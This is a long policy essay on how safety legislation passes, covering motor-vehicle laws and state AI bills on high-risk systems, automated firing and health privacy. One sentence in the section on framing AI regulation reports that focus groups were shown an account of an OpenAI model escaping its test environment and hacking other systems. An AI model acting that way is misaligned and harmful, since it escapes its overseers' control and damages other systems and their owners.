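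The 1964 election had also given Democrats their largest House majority since 1936. The votes on the bill were unanimous, so they did not need that majority for final passage, but a friendlier Congress may have made it easier to strengthen the bill in committee. The act gave the Secretary less than five months to issue the first standards and told him to base them on existing ones. That deadline would have been reckless without earlier work on standards, but engineers had studied crashes for years and the government had its list of 17 items.

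The scandal best explains the strength of the final law. Kahn described Ribicoff's original proposal as mild and wrote that the House toughened its version to avoid looking as if it had "sold out" to industry. It was hard for carmakers to ask legislators to trust their judgment on safety while they were apologizing for their treatment of a witness. Some federal law would probably have passed in 1966 anyway, but it might have given the Secretary more discretion over the standards or let the industry set more of their timing.

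Deaths kept rising after the act passed and peaked at 54,589 in 1972, although deaths per mile fell. The rise doesn't show that the standards failed, because people were driving more and the standards applied mainly to new cars, so most cars on the road did not meet them for several years. The fall in deaths per mile cannot all be credited to the act, because roads were also improving. The first large drop in total deaths came in 1974, when an oil shortage reduced driving and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

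### Toyota and the bill that arrived too late

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and killed four people, one of whom had called emergency services from the car. Toyota then recalled millions of vehicles, first because floor mats could trap the accelerator and later because some pedals were slow to return. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, had opened eight investigations into sudden acceleration in Toyotas since 2003. Some drivers and engineers suspected the cars' electronics, but the agency had no software engineers.

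The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 2010* (2010) describes a bill that Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia introduced that May. The bill would have set standards for electronic systems and for brakes that override the accelerator, required crash data recorders in all new cars, and let the government immediately stop sales of a dangerous vehicle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost the government $761 million over five years and expected significant costs for manufacturers.

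The committee approved the bill by voice vote in June, but two senators wanted changes before a floor vote. Kay Bailey Hutchison, the senior Republican, questioned the funding and the duties on used-car dealers, while Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, wanted to be sure that the bill treated domestic and foreign companies equally. According to the govinfo index, the committee did not file the bill until November 29. Its written report came out on December 21, a day before Congress adjourned for good. The House version had only four cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.5381*. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 2010* (2010) included dissenting views. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

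The case for the electronics rules had also weakened. In February 2011, NHTSA announced that NASA engineers had found no electronic fault that could cause high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota still paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about the mats and pedals.

Rockefeller and three other supporters of the 2010 bill tried again in July 2011 with the U.S. Senate's *Motor Vehicle and Highway Safety Improvement Act of 2011* (2011). This time they could attach it to a larger transport bill. Federal transport programs had been running on temporary extensions since 2009, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 112-261*, so Congress had strong reasons to pass a new transport law. The Senate passed the larger bill by 74 to 22 in March 2012, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 283* (2012). The law took effect that year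 with reduced safety provisions, and another transport law followed in 2015.

| Provision of the 2010 bill | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Warning sounds for quiet electric cars | Separate law, January 2011 |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the car industry | 2012 transport law |
| Electronics experts' council at NHTSA | 2012 transport law |
| Better public information on recalls | 2012 transport law, with searches by vehicle number |
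| Higher maximum penalties | $35 million in 2012, $105 million in 2015 |
| Standards for electronic systems | Reduced in 2012 to a study |
| Crash data recorders in all new cars | Not required; 2015 law gave owners control of the data |
| Brakes that override the accelerator | Not in either transport law |
| Power to stop sales immediately | Not in either transport law |

The sound requirement was not a second attempt, because it came from a separate bill already pending in 2010. Of the other provisions, Congress kept most of those on information and penalties after public attention faded, but dropped those that would have changed how cars were built. If NASA was right about the electronics, it may have been reasonable to give up an immediate standard for them. The case for brakes that override the accelerator depends less on whether electronics were at fault, because such brakes would also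 help a driver with a trapped pedal. Safety Research & Strategies (2015), a consultancy, published a complaint that many safety provisions had been left "on the cutting room floor" in 2015 too.

### A law in twelve weeks and a rule in ten years

Congress had acted much faster in 2000. That August, Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires whose treads could peel off, often causing Ford Explorers to roll over. Investigators learned that Ford had already replaced tires in other countries without telling NHTSA. President Clinton signed the TREAD Act on November 1, twelve weeks after the recall. The act required manufacturers to report foreign recalls and to regularly send NHTSA data on complaints, warranty claims, injuries and deaths. It also raised penalties and required new tire standards and warnings of low tire pressure.

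The new reports were of limited use when investigators defined the problem too narrowly. NHTSA was collecting them during most of its Toyota investigations, yet it closed several without finding a defect. In one, it limited the inquiry to cars that accelerated from a standstill, which reduced 114 possible cases to 11.

No comparable national scandal prompted the rear-visibility law. In 2002 a Long Island pediatrician backed over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, because he couldn't see behind his vehicle. Families in similar cases campaigned with safety groups, and bills named after Cameron failed before Congress passed one with bipartisan support. President George W. Bush signed it in February 2008. It ordered NHTSA to expand the area drivers must be able to see behind them, but only to consider requiring power windows that reverse when they hit an obstruction.

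The law set a deadline of 2011 for the visibility rule but let the Secretary of Transportation extend it, which successive secretaries did repeatedly. Safety groups and parents sued in 2013. NHTSA issued the rule in 2014, and it applied to all new light vehicles from May 2018. Cost was the main difficulty. NHTSA expected cameras to prevent about 60 deaths a year once most vehicles had them, and to cost roughly $140 for a vehicle with no existing display. NHTSA itself estimated that the total cost would exceed the benefits it could express in money. Supporters answered that this comparison gave too little weight to young children's deaths and to what it meant for a parent to cause one.

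| Measure | Cause of the harm | Main demand on companies | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREAD Act, 2000 | Clear early on | Report information and improve tires | Twelve weeks |
| Rear-visibility law, 2008 | Clear | Add equipment to every vehicle | More than five years, then ten to full effect |
| Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 2010 | Disputed | Redesign vehicles, add recorders and report more | Failed; parts enacted from 2012 |

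The law that passed quickly dealt with an identifiable failure, and its remedy mostly concerned information. It reached a vote just before an election, while the recall was still in the news. The rear-visibility campaign also had a clear cause, but its victims were scattered and the equipment was expensive, so it depended on persistent sponsors. The 2010 bill dealt with a problem whose cause was disputed, and it included a wide range of costly requirements. An election was approaching then too, which suggests that a deadline helps only when legislators are close to agreement. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler bill might still have failed in 2010 for lack of floor time.

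### How often disasters lead to laws

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often disasters lead to American safety laws. Researchers can easily list the disasters that led to famous laws, but they would also need an equally complete list of the disasters that didn't. The estimate also depends on whether a minor amendment or a postponed rule counts as a response.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt et al., 2021) makes the broadest comparison, covering natural hazards in 85 countries over eight years. Countries that had more disasters, or worse ones, generally did not improve their disaster risk policies more than others did, after accounting for income and the policies they began with. Floods and earthquakes have no manufacturer to blame, so the finding may not apply to defective products. It still gives reason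 to doubt that disasters normally lead to reform, and it fits Birkland's view that much depends on the advocates who are already organized.

### AI incidents so far

The death of Adam Raine in April 2025 is the AI incident most clearly linked to a revived bill, California's bill on children's chatbots. The legislature was already considering the first version when his parents sued OpenAI that August. The case gave legislators a reason to try again after the governor vetoed that version, but they still had to change the remedy.

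Legislators who cite AI incidents also have less evidence than Ribicoff had of how widespread the harm is. He could compare deaths from year to year, while they often have to argue from individual lawsuits, which cannot show whether a harm is common or growing. California's annual incident summaries under SB 53, which begin in 2027, will help only partly, because the law's reporting rules concern catastrophic risks from frontier models and leave out most harms to individual users.

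## Changing who signs, or their reasons for signing: state AI bills from 2023 to 2026

The sponsor of a vetoed bill knows when the next election is and can wait for a new governor, or return to the same one once another veto would be politically damaging. Virginia elected a new governor in 2025 but did not revive its vetoed bill on high-risk AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version of a workplace bill less than a year after vetoing the original, and Connecticut enacted an AI law under a governor who had opposed two earlier bills. Some sponsors return while the governor's original objection still stands. California's bills to keep human drivers in autonomous trucks failed in three successive years.

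### Virginia: a new governor, but no new bill on high-risk AI

Virginia's legislature narrowly passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill covered AI used in important decisions about education, employment, financial services, health care and legal services. According to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of these systems and try to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems would have had to have a risk management plan or follow an industry-supported framework. Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

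Legislators had already made concessions to business. The bill defined high-risk systems more narrowly than Colorado's 2024 law did, as the law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto it. The Chamber argued that nobody had properly analyzed what the bill's liability and impact assessments would mean for smaller businesses, or whether the bill conflicted with existing Virginia law. It wanted legislators to rely on current laws first and add rules only for harms those laws missed.

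Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025, objecting to "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" (quoted in Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*). National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the expected compliance cost for AI developers at nearly $30 million. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many companies would have shared it. The article also reports Youngkin's view that such rigid rules did not suit a fast-changing industry. Because he objected to the framework as a whole, the sponsors had no single provision to remove. Waiting for another governor made sense, since Virginia bars governors from serving consecutive terms and Youngkin was due to leave in January 2026.

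Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced him, and her party enlarged its majority in the House of Delegates. No new version of HB 2094 became law in 2026. Spanberger instead signed HB 797 and its Senate companion, SB 384, on "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that would check whether AI systems meet safety standards. The bills resemble the original version of Senator McNerney's SB 813 in California. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes this approach, reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

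The Virginia law only orders a study and places no duties on AI companies, though Fathom called it "landmark" legislation. According to *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills*, the law firm Williams Mullen's list of the session's results, a joint legislative commission had to report by November 1, 2026. Under the text published by the Virginia General Assembly, the commission must examine other states' practices and the cost of a verification system. If it recommends such a system, it must also consider whether the state could license the verifiers.

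HB 797 was not a second attempt at HB 2094, the vetoed bill on discrimination. It concerns personal injury and property damage, and includes none of HB 2094's main duties. Legislators also postponed a chatbot bill to 2027.

The change of governor removed the obstacle that had stopped HB 2094, but supporters still had to rebuild a majority for a bill that had barely passed. Colorado's trouble with its similar 2024 law may have discouraged legislators, and a study was much easier to support.

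### California's bills on automated managers

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have regulated how employers use automated decision systems, software that produces scores, classifications or recommendations to assist or replace human judgment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before using a new system for decisions on matters such as pay, schedules or promotion, to keep a list of all their systems, and to notify job applicants. It would also have barred employers from disciplining or firing anyone solely on the basis of a system's output.

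The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. The federation later cited a commercial survey from 2025 in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. It also described Amazon delivery drivers who automatically lost access to work after late deliveries, even when a traffic jam or locked gate had caused the delay.

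Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he called the notice requirements "unfocused" because they covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to barring employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, since ratings can help them reward good workers. He shared McNerney's concern about automated discipline and firing, but wanted to see how well new state privacy regulations dealt with it before adding a law.

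McNerney introduced SB 947 on February 2, 2026, a month before the Senate formally let the veto of SB 7 stand. The early text only partly answered the governor's concerns, though Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, a law firm's commentary, presented the bill as an answer to them. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, reports that McNerney had dropped the advance notices and the rules on job applicants but kept the limit on customer ratings and added several provisions stricter than anything in SB 7. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), omits most of those additions.

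| Provision | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947 at the April hearing | SB 947, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Same | Employees only |
| Notice before use | To workers and job applicants | None | None |
| When a person must check a decision to discipline or fire | Employer relies mainly on the system | System assists in any way | Employer relies mainly on the system |
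| If the check does not support the output | No specific rule | Employer cannot use the output | Same |
| Customer ratings | Cannot be the only or main input | Same | No limit |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Limited only to protect legal rights | Banned | Limited only to protect legal rights |
| Using personal data to set pay | No specific limit | Restricted | No specific limit |
| Workers' access to their data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy, with the system's output and supporting evidence | Description of the data |
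| Private right of action | None | Yes | None |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 | $500 per violation |

The enacted law, SB 947, is narrower than SB 7 but stronger in two respects. First, SB 7 required a person to review the system's output and any other relevant information, but had no rule for what happened if the reviewer disagreed with the output. SB 947 forbids the employer to use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Second, SB 947 makes violations easier for officials to prove. Once they show that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules.

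One weakness of the human check is that the reviewer may corroborate an output using the same data that produced it. If a system recommends firing someone over low customer ratings, a manager could confirm the recommendation by reading those ratings, even if they were unfair. Workers' protection will depend on how seriously employers and the state's Labor Commissioner take the review.

The law may also miss some of the cases that motivated it. The committee's analysis describes a man named Diallo, whose employer's computers locked him out of the building and ended his contract because a departing manager had not renewed it in a new system. The company took three weeks to find out why. SB 947 covers systems derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and a program that only acts on an expired contract might not qualify. The law also doesn't cover delivery drivers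 who work as independent contractors.

### What employers objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce had welcomed the veto of SB 7 and offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach" (CalChamber, 2025). In April 2026, it and other employer groups complained that SB 947 undid amendments they had won the year before. Employers would have had to conduct an independent investigation before a dismissal, whether a system contributed 1 percent or 99 percent of the decision. The groups also feared that giving workers access to the supporting evidence would expose confidential interviews and legal advice. They said a general ban on predicting behavior could stop banks from using software that detects fraud by employees.

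Uber and Lyft objected to covering independent contractors. They pointed out that a 2020 ballot measure, Proposition 22, already let their drivers appeal removal from the apps. A 2025 law also let drivers bargain collectively over such removals. The companies warned that the limit on customer ratings would apply even when riders had reported serious safety incidents.

Cities, counties and schools complained instead that nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing these systems, and that union agreements already let most of their staff appeal personnel decisions. They also expected requests for data to take up the time of small human resources departments.

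The amendments met most of the private employers' demands. Employers again had to check a decision only when they relied mainly on a system. The amendments also removed the general ban on predicting behavior, the limit on ratings, the private right of action and the coverage of contractors. Public employers remained covered. The Chamber's point about minor uses of software was sound, because investigating every decision would have taken employers time even when a person had really made the choice. Removing contractors is harder to defend as a way to narrow the bill's focus, since app-based companies are among the heaviest users of automated management.

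The Assembly passed the final bill 53 to 14, compared with 45 to 17 for SB 7. The Senate's vote barely changed, from 28–9 to 28–10.

### Redrafting or political pressure

Newsom also had new political reasons to sign. He could not run for governor again, and most observers expected him to seek the presidency in 2028. In February 2026, the national union federation AFL-CIO and labor leaders from several states told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that unions pressed him to sign nine AI bills and that he signed seven, including SB 947 on September 30. The two he vetoed would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI and protected health care workers who refused to follow an AI recommendation.

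Redrafting clearly mattered. SB 947 left out the two features of SB 7 that Newsom had criticized most specifically, the broad notices and the limit on customer ratings. During 2026 it also lost provisions that he had not mentioned in the veto message. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's story, lists these as an appeals process, workers' right to sue and the coverage of contractors. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill". McNerney would not have needed to give up so much if union pressure alone had been enough.

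The privacy regulations are the best evidence that something besides the text had changed. Newsom had wanted to assess how well they worked before signing a new law. The state completed them in September 2025 but gave businesses already using automated systems for important decisions until January 1, 2027 to comply, so he could not have made that assessment by September 2026. In April, the Senate committee's staff had asked whether McNerney had found any gaps in the regulations for his bill to fill. SB 947 avoids some conflict by leaving the regulations in force and delaying its own duties until July 1, 2027. Its narrower scope and later start may have made Newsom more willing to act before he could assess the regulations.

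Newsom signed seven of the nine union bills, or 78 percent, compared with 87 percent of all bills in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the union bills were more controversial than most and nine is a small number. Still, it provides no evidence that a union endorsement won his signature for any bill. Some of the signed bills had also been more ambitious at first. The April version of Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes's SB 951 would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. It would also have given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs there. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), based on the governor's announcement, describes the signed laws as requiring employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff.

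A presidential campaign gave Newsom reasons to resist unions as well as to please them. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI if He Wants to Be President* reported that Meta, OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz were backing political committees to support candidates friendly to AI. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, said she would not want to be "the governor who caused a recession", especially before running for federal office. Newsom's spokesperson said he already had the country's most comprehensive and pro-worker approach to AI.

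Public opinion may have mattered as much as the unions. Johnson cited an August 2026 Pew poll in which fear of losing jobs was the main reason Americans were concerned about AI. That fear made a law against automated firing attractive to a candidate even without an endorsement. The AFL-CIO had not promised one, and its spokesperson said after the signing that it was too soon to discuss it. Newsom was also acting on the last bills of his final regular session, so he had little to gain from waiting for a better version.

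The most likely explanation is that pressure from unions and voters made Newsom willing to accept some law on automated firing, and the amendments made SB 947 acceptable to him. The public record doesn't show whether he would have signed the same text in 2025. His veto message suggests he might have asked McNerney to wait.

Labor also influenced the legislature. Assemblymember Sade Elhawary's AB 1331, which restricts surveillance in places such as workplace bathrooms, stalled on the Senate floor in 2025 and passed in 2026. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan's 2025 bill on workplace surveillance died in committee, and a year later Newsom signed Bryan's AB 1883 on the same subject. Neither bill reached Newsom in 2025, so a change in his incentives alone cannot explain the progress in 2026.

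Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a "breakthrough moment in tech policy" in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). She said that employers had previously faced no rules on electronic monitoring and automated management. That was an exaggeration in California, where privacy law already gave workers some rights over their data and a 2021 law limited productivity quotas. But those laws did not require a person to confirm an automated decision to fire someone.

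### Connecticut: opposition without a veto message

In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney also had to persuade a governor of his own party, Ned Lamont, who stopped Maroney's bills before they reached his desk. Maroney's 2024 bill, SB 2, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination, much like the law Colorado adopted that spring. The Senate passed it 24 to 12. Lamont worried about Connecticut moving ahead of other states and made clear he might veto the bill, and the House never voted on it.

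Maroney returned in 2025 with a softer bill, also numbered SB 2, and the Senate passed it 32 to 4. He had answered some legislators' objections and gained eight Senate votes over the earlier bill, but he had not won over Lamont, whose opposition mattered most, and the House again did not vote. House leaders had little reason to hold a long debate, or to ask members for a difficult vote, if Lamont was likely to veto the bill.

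Connecticut enacted an AI law in 2026 while Lamont was still governor, so a change of governor cannot explain the result. The roles of redrafting and political incentives are harder to separate than in California, because neither of Maroney's earlier bills reached Lamont and he never wrote a veto message setting out which provisions he would have accepted. A governor who blocks a bill by threatening a veto can later change position without explaining why a written objection no longer applies.

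### Autonomous trucks: an objection that redrafting could not meet

California's truck bills also had strong union support, but the governor objected to their central requirement. AB 316, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, argued that the rule would protect other road users as well as jobs. Companies developing the trucks replied that keeping a driver on board would remove much of the economic benefit of automation, even if a truck could drive safely alone.

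Newsom vetoed AB 316 in September 2023. He considered it unnecessary because the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate autonomous vehicles and was working on rules for heavy ones. The legislature passed a very similar bill, AB 2286, the next year, and he vetoed it for much the same reason. Another attempt, AB 33, failed in 2025.

Assemblymember Lowenthal could drop the mobile requirement from the bill on browser privacy signals and still have a useful bill, but Aguiar-Curry's truck bills would have lost their purpose without the requirement for a human operator. Newsom wanted a specialized agency, rather than the legislature, to decide when trucks could drive without a human operator. The agency could consider evidence about particular vehicles and update its rules more easily. But supporters of the bills had reason to doubt that a vehicle regulator would give much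 weight to drivers' jobs, which are outside its main area of responsibility.

A compromise might have required operators only until the trucks met a defined safety standard. That would have addressed part of the safety concern but protected drivers only temporarily. The Teamsters' support did not prevent either veto, although Newsom was already a prominent national Democrat in 2023 and 2024. After he leaves office in January 2027, supporters of the operator requirement can bring it to a governor who has not vetoed it before.

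## Changing what the bill is about: from general privacy to health data in Washington State

A sponsor who cannot pass a disputed provision in one bill can sometimes pass it in a bill on a different subject. Legislators in Washington State failed to pass a general privacy law in 2019, 2020 and 2021, mainly because they disagreed about whether consumers should be able to sue. In 2023 they passed a law on health data that lets consumers sue.

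"Reframing" can mean writing a new bill about a different harm, which changes whom the bill covers and who will lobby for it. It can also mean a much smaller change, which is describing the same bill in new terms, such as presenting AI testing as a matter of national security instead of consumer protection. Advocates put a lot of effort into new descriptions, but there is little evidence that these alone get bills passed.

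### How often lobbyists change the terms of a debate

The wording of a choice can affect what people choose. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Many more chose radiation when researchers told them how many patients died rather than how many survived, although the odds were the same.

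The political scientist William Riker collected a dozen cases in which politicians won by introducing a new argument. In one, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop a shipment of nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States but didn't have enough votes to win by arguing that the gas was dangerous. He argued instead that the president had ignored the Senate's right to be consulted, and he won. Because Riker's cases are all successes, they don't show how often the tactic works.

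To find out how often debates change, Berry and colleagues used the 98 randomly sampled lobbying issues from the Baumgartner team's larger study. They recorded the main arguments on each issue, then interviewed one participant again 18 to 24 months later and checked press coverage. They coded an issue as stable if people still debated it in the same general terms, as partly reframed if an important new argument had joined the old ones, and as completely reframed if a new argument had become dominant.

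Only four of the 98 issues changed, three of them partly and one completely. If we leave out the issues that had already ended by the first interviews, four of 85 changed, or about 5 percent.

Even in these four cases, clever wording had little to do with the reframing. The complete reframing concerned a tax on telephone bills, which phone companies wanted Congress to repeal. The economy weakened, and legislators became unwilling to give up $5 billion a year. A bankruptcy bill became entangled in a dispute over the debts of anti-abortion protesters. The Bush administration changed a debate about forest roads by writing a new policy that gave local officials control. The dispute over taxing internet sales was the only one reframed mainly by a new argument, which was fairness to ordinary shops.

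According to Berry and colleagues, debates are so stable because opponents notice and answer new arguments, lobbyists have already invested in research that supports the old ones, and coalition members have to agree on any change of message. Their study did not measure how often lobbyists tried to reframe an issue, so 4 percent is not a success rate. It also began when most of the issues were well advanced, and a sponsor may have more freedom to define a new issue.

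### Frames for AI regulation

Studies of AI messages mostly find that messages about concrete harms persuade people better than messages about distant ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations. Their method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them increases support for a law.

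Talking about AI catastrophe does not seem to make people care less about AI's other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In two of them, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about existential risk.

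A real incident may make catastrophic risk more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives in the first round. In the second, the consultancy replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants found this account much more persuasive. The report gives no sample size, and the second round also used other new messages. Participants in the first round had supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

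The best evidence on support for government action comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either no statement or one of three fictitious political statements about AI, automation and the economy. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether the respondent would sign a petition. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention.

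| Statement | Change in support for intervention | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, with a promise to protect workers | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic, with a promise to promote AI | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement therefore changed opinions without making people more willing to act on them. About two months later, a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups.

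Opponents of regulation can use framing too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it.

The evidence on national security is less direct. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found support for oversight ranging from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards as an alternative to no regulation. The questions described different policies and used different formats, so the gap does not measure the effect of presenting a bill as a security measure. Republicans supported the testing more than Democrats did, by 65 percent to 56 percent. Emphasizing security might therefore help a sponsor who needs Republican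 votes, even if overall support stays the same.

### Why survey support may not move a legislature

If 78 percent of voters already prefer mandatory standards to no regulation, a message that raises support by a few points does little to help a sponsor whose bill is stuck in committee. Legislators respond more to voters who care enough to act, and few voters act. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. The petition link appeared at the end of the survey, which may have put some people off.

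People can also support a rule without treating it as a priority. In a five-country survey from June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. AI has probably risen in the ranking since, and 74 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute poll expected it to become a more important political issue. But participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups rarely connected the threat AI posed to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

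Pollsters also tend to ask about a bill's purpose, while legislators often disagree about how to enforce it. Washington's general privacy bill had overwhelming support in the state Senate but still failed over enforcement.

### The Washington Privacy Act

Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat and technology entrepreneur, introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019. It drew on the European Union's data protection law and would have let residents see the data companies held about them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act* (2019), many people thought the bill was certain to pass because Democrats controlled the state government. Then House members proposed stronger protections, including on facial recognition, and the bill missed its deadline for a vote.

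The second bill, in 2020, again passed the Senate almost unanimously. The Senate wanted only the attorney general to enforce it, while the House wanted consumers to be able to sue as well. *Washington Privacy Act Fails* (Byte Back, 2020) reports that Carlyle identified this disagreement as the only insurmountable obstacle. He called the impasse "a question of enforcement" in *Carlyle issues statement on Washington Privacy Act* (Washington Senate Democrats, 2020).

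Carlyle revised the bill again for 2021 at the request of privacy and business groups. The new bill gave the attorney general's office more money for enforcement but still did not let consumers sue, according to IAPP's *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3* (2021). The Senate passed it 48 to 1. The House Civil Rights and Judiciary Committee then voted 11 to 6 along party lines to add a private right of action, as JD Supra (2021) reported.

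The House committee's version was a compromise that would have let consumers ask a court to stop a violation and recover their legal fees, but not win damages. An opponent quoted in IAPP's *House fails to pass WPA* still called it "a huge gift to the trial lawyers" that would not have meaningfully improved privacy. Some privacy advocates wanted much more. Representative Shelley Kloba introduced a competing People's Privacy Act, which would generally have required companies to get permission before using personal data. The session ended in April without a House vote on Carlyle's bill.

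Three years of redrafting the rest of the bill did not settle the two chambers' disagreement over one provision. Describing the bill differently would not have helped either, since almost every senator already supported its stated purpose.

### A narrower subject with a stronger remedy

In June 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. Abortion remained legal in Washington, but neighboring Idaho banned it in most cases. Search histories, location records and period-tracking apps could reveal that someone had sought an abortion. The federal health privacy law covers medical providers and insurers, but not most apps and websites.

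Representative Vandana Slatter, a pharmacist, introduced the My Health My Data Act at the attorney general's request, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1155* (2023). Governor Jay Inslee signed it in April 2023. The act was a second attempt at part of Carlyle's proposal, because it kept the consent requirement for sensitive data and the rights to see and delete data.

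| Subject | Washington Privacy Act, Senate version of 2021 | My Health My Data Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Most personal data | Data that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health |
| Organizations covered | Those handling data on 100,000 consumers, or 25,000 if they earned over a quarter of their revenue by selling data | No minimum size; nonprofits included |
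| Collecting and sharing data | Consent for sensitive data; a right to opt out of targeted advertising and some profiling | Separate consent to collect and to share, unless necessary for a service the consumer requested |
| Selling data | Right to opt out | Signed authorization |
| Other individual rights | See, correct and delete data | See and delete data; withdraw consent |
| Tracking around health facilities | No specific ban | Ban on virtual boundaries used to track people, collect health data or send related messages |
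| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general and private lawsuits |

The health law covers much less data than Carlyle's bill but applies to many smaller organizations. Its definition of health data includes conclusions that a company draws from other information, such as a guess from someone's purchases that they are pregnant. People from other states have rights under the law if a company collects their health data in Washington, which matters to patients who travel there for an abortion.

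Consumers sue through the state's existing Consumer Protection Act and can recover their actual losses and legal fees. A court can also increase the damages to as much as three times the loss, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1155*. A plaintiff under that act must normally prove five things: an unfair or deceptive practice, a connection to commerce, an effect on the public interest, an injury to business or property, and a causal link between the practice and the injury. A violation of the health law automatically satisfies the first three. The last two still seriously limit claims, because a person whose abortion or illness becomes known may suffer greatly without losing any money.

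The right to sue was in doubt until late in the process. The Nexus of Privacy's *My Health My Data goes to the Governor's desk*, an activist's account, credits the Senate Law and Justice Committee with restoring a strong version of it. The rest of the final bill stayed close to a House committee's text, which the activist considered weaker than the original. Supporters therefore compromised on other provisions even after narrowing the bill to health data, but won a stronger remedy than the House committee had proposed for general privacy in 2021.

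The law's breadth has drawbacks. The Future of Privacy Forum warned in *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) that the law's location rules could affect many organizations and uses of data. A small business may not know whether ordinary purchase records reveal something about a customer's health, and the risk of a lawsuit could lead it to ask for consent more often than customers find useful. Supporters can reply that a narrower definition of health data would let companies infer a pregnancy from shopping records without asking for consent.

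### The subject, the ruling and the coalition

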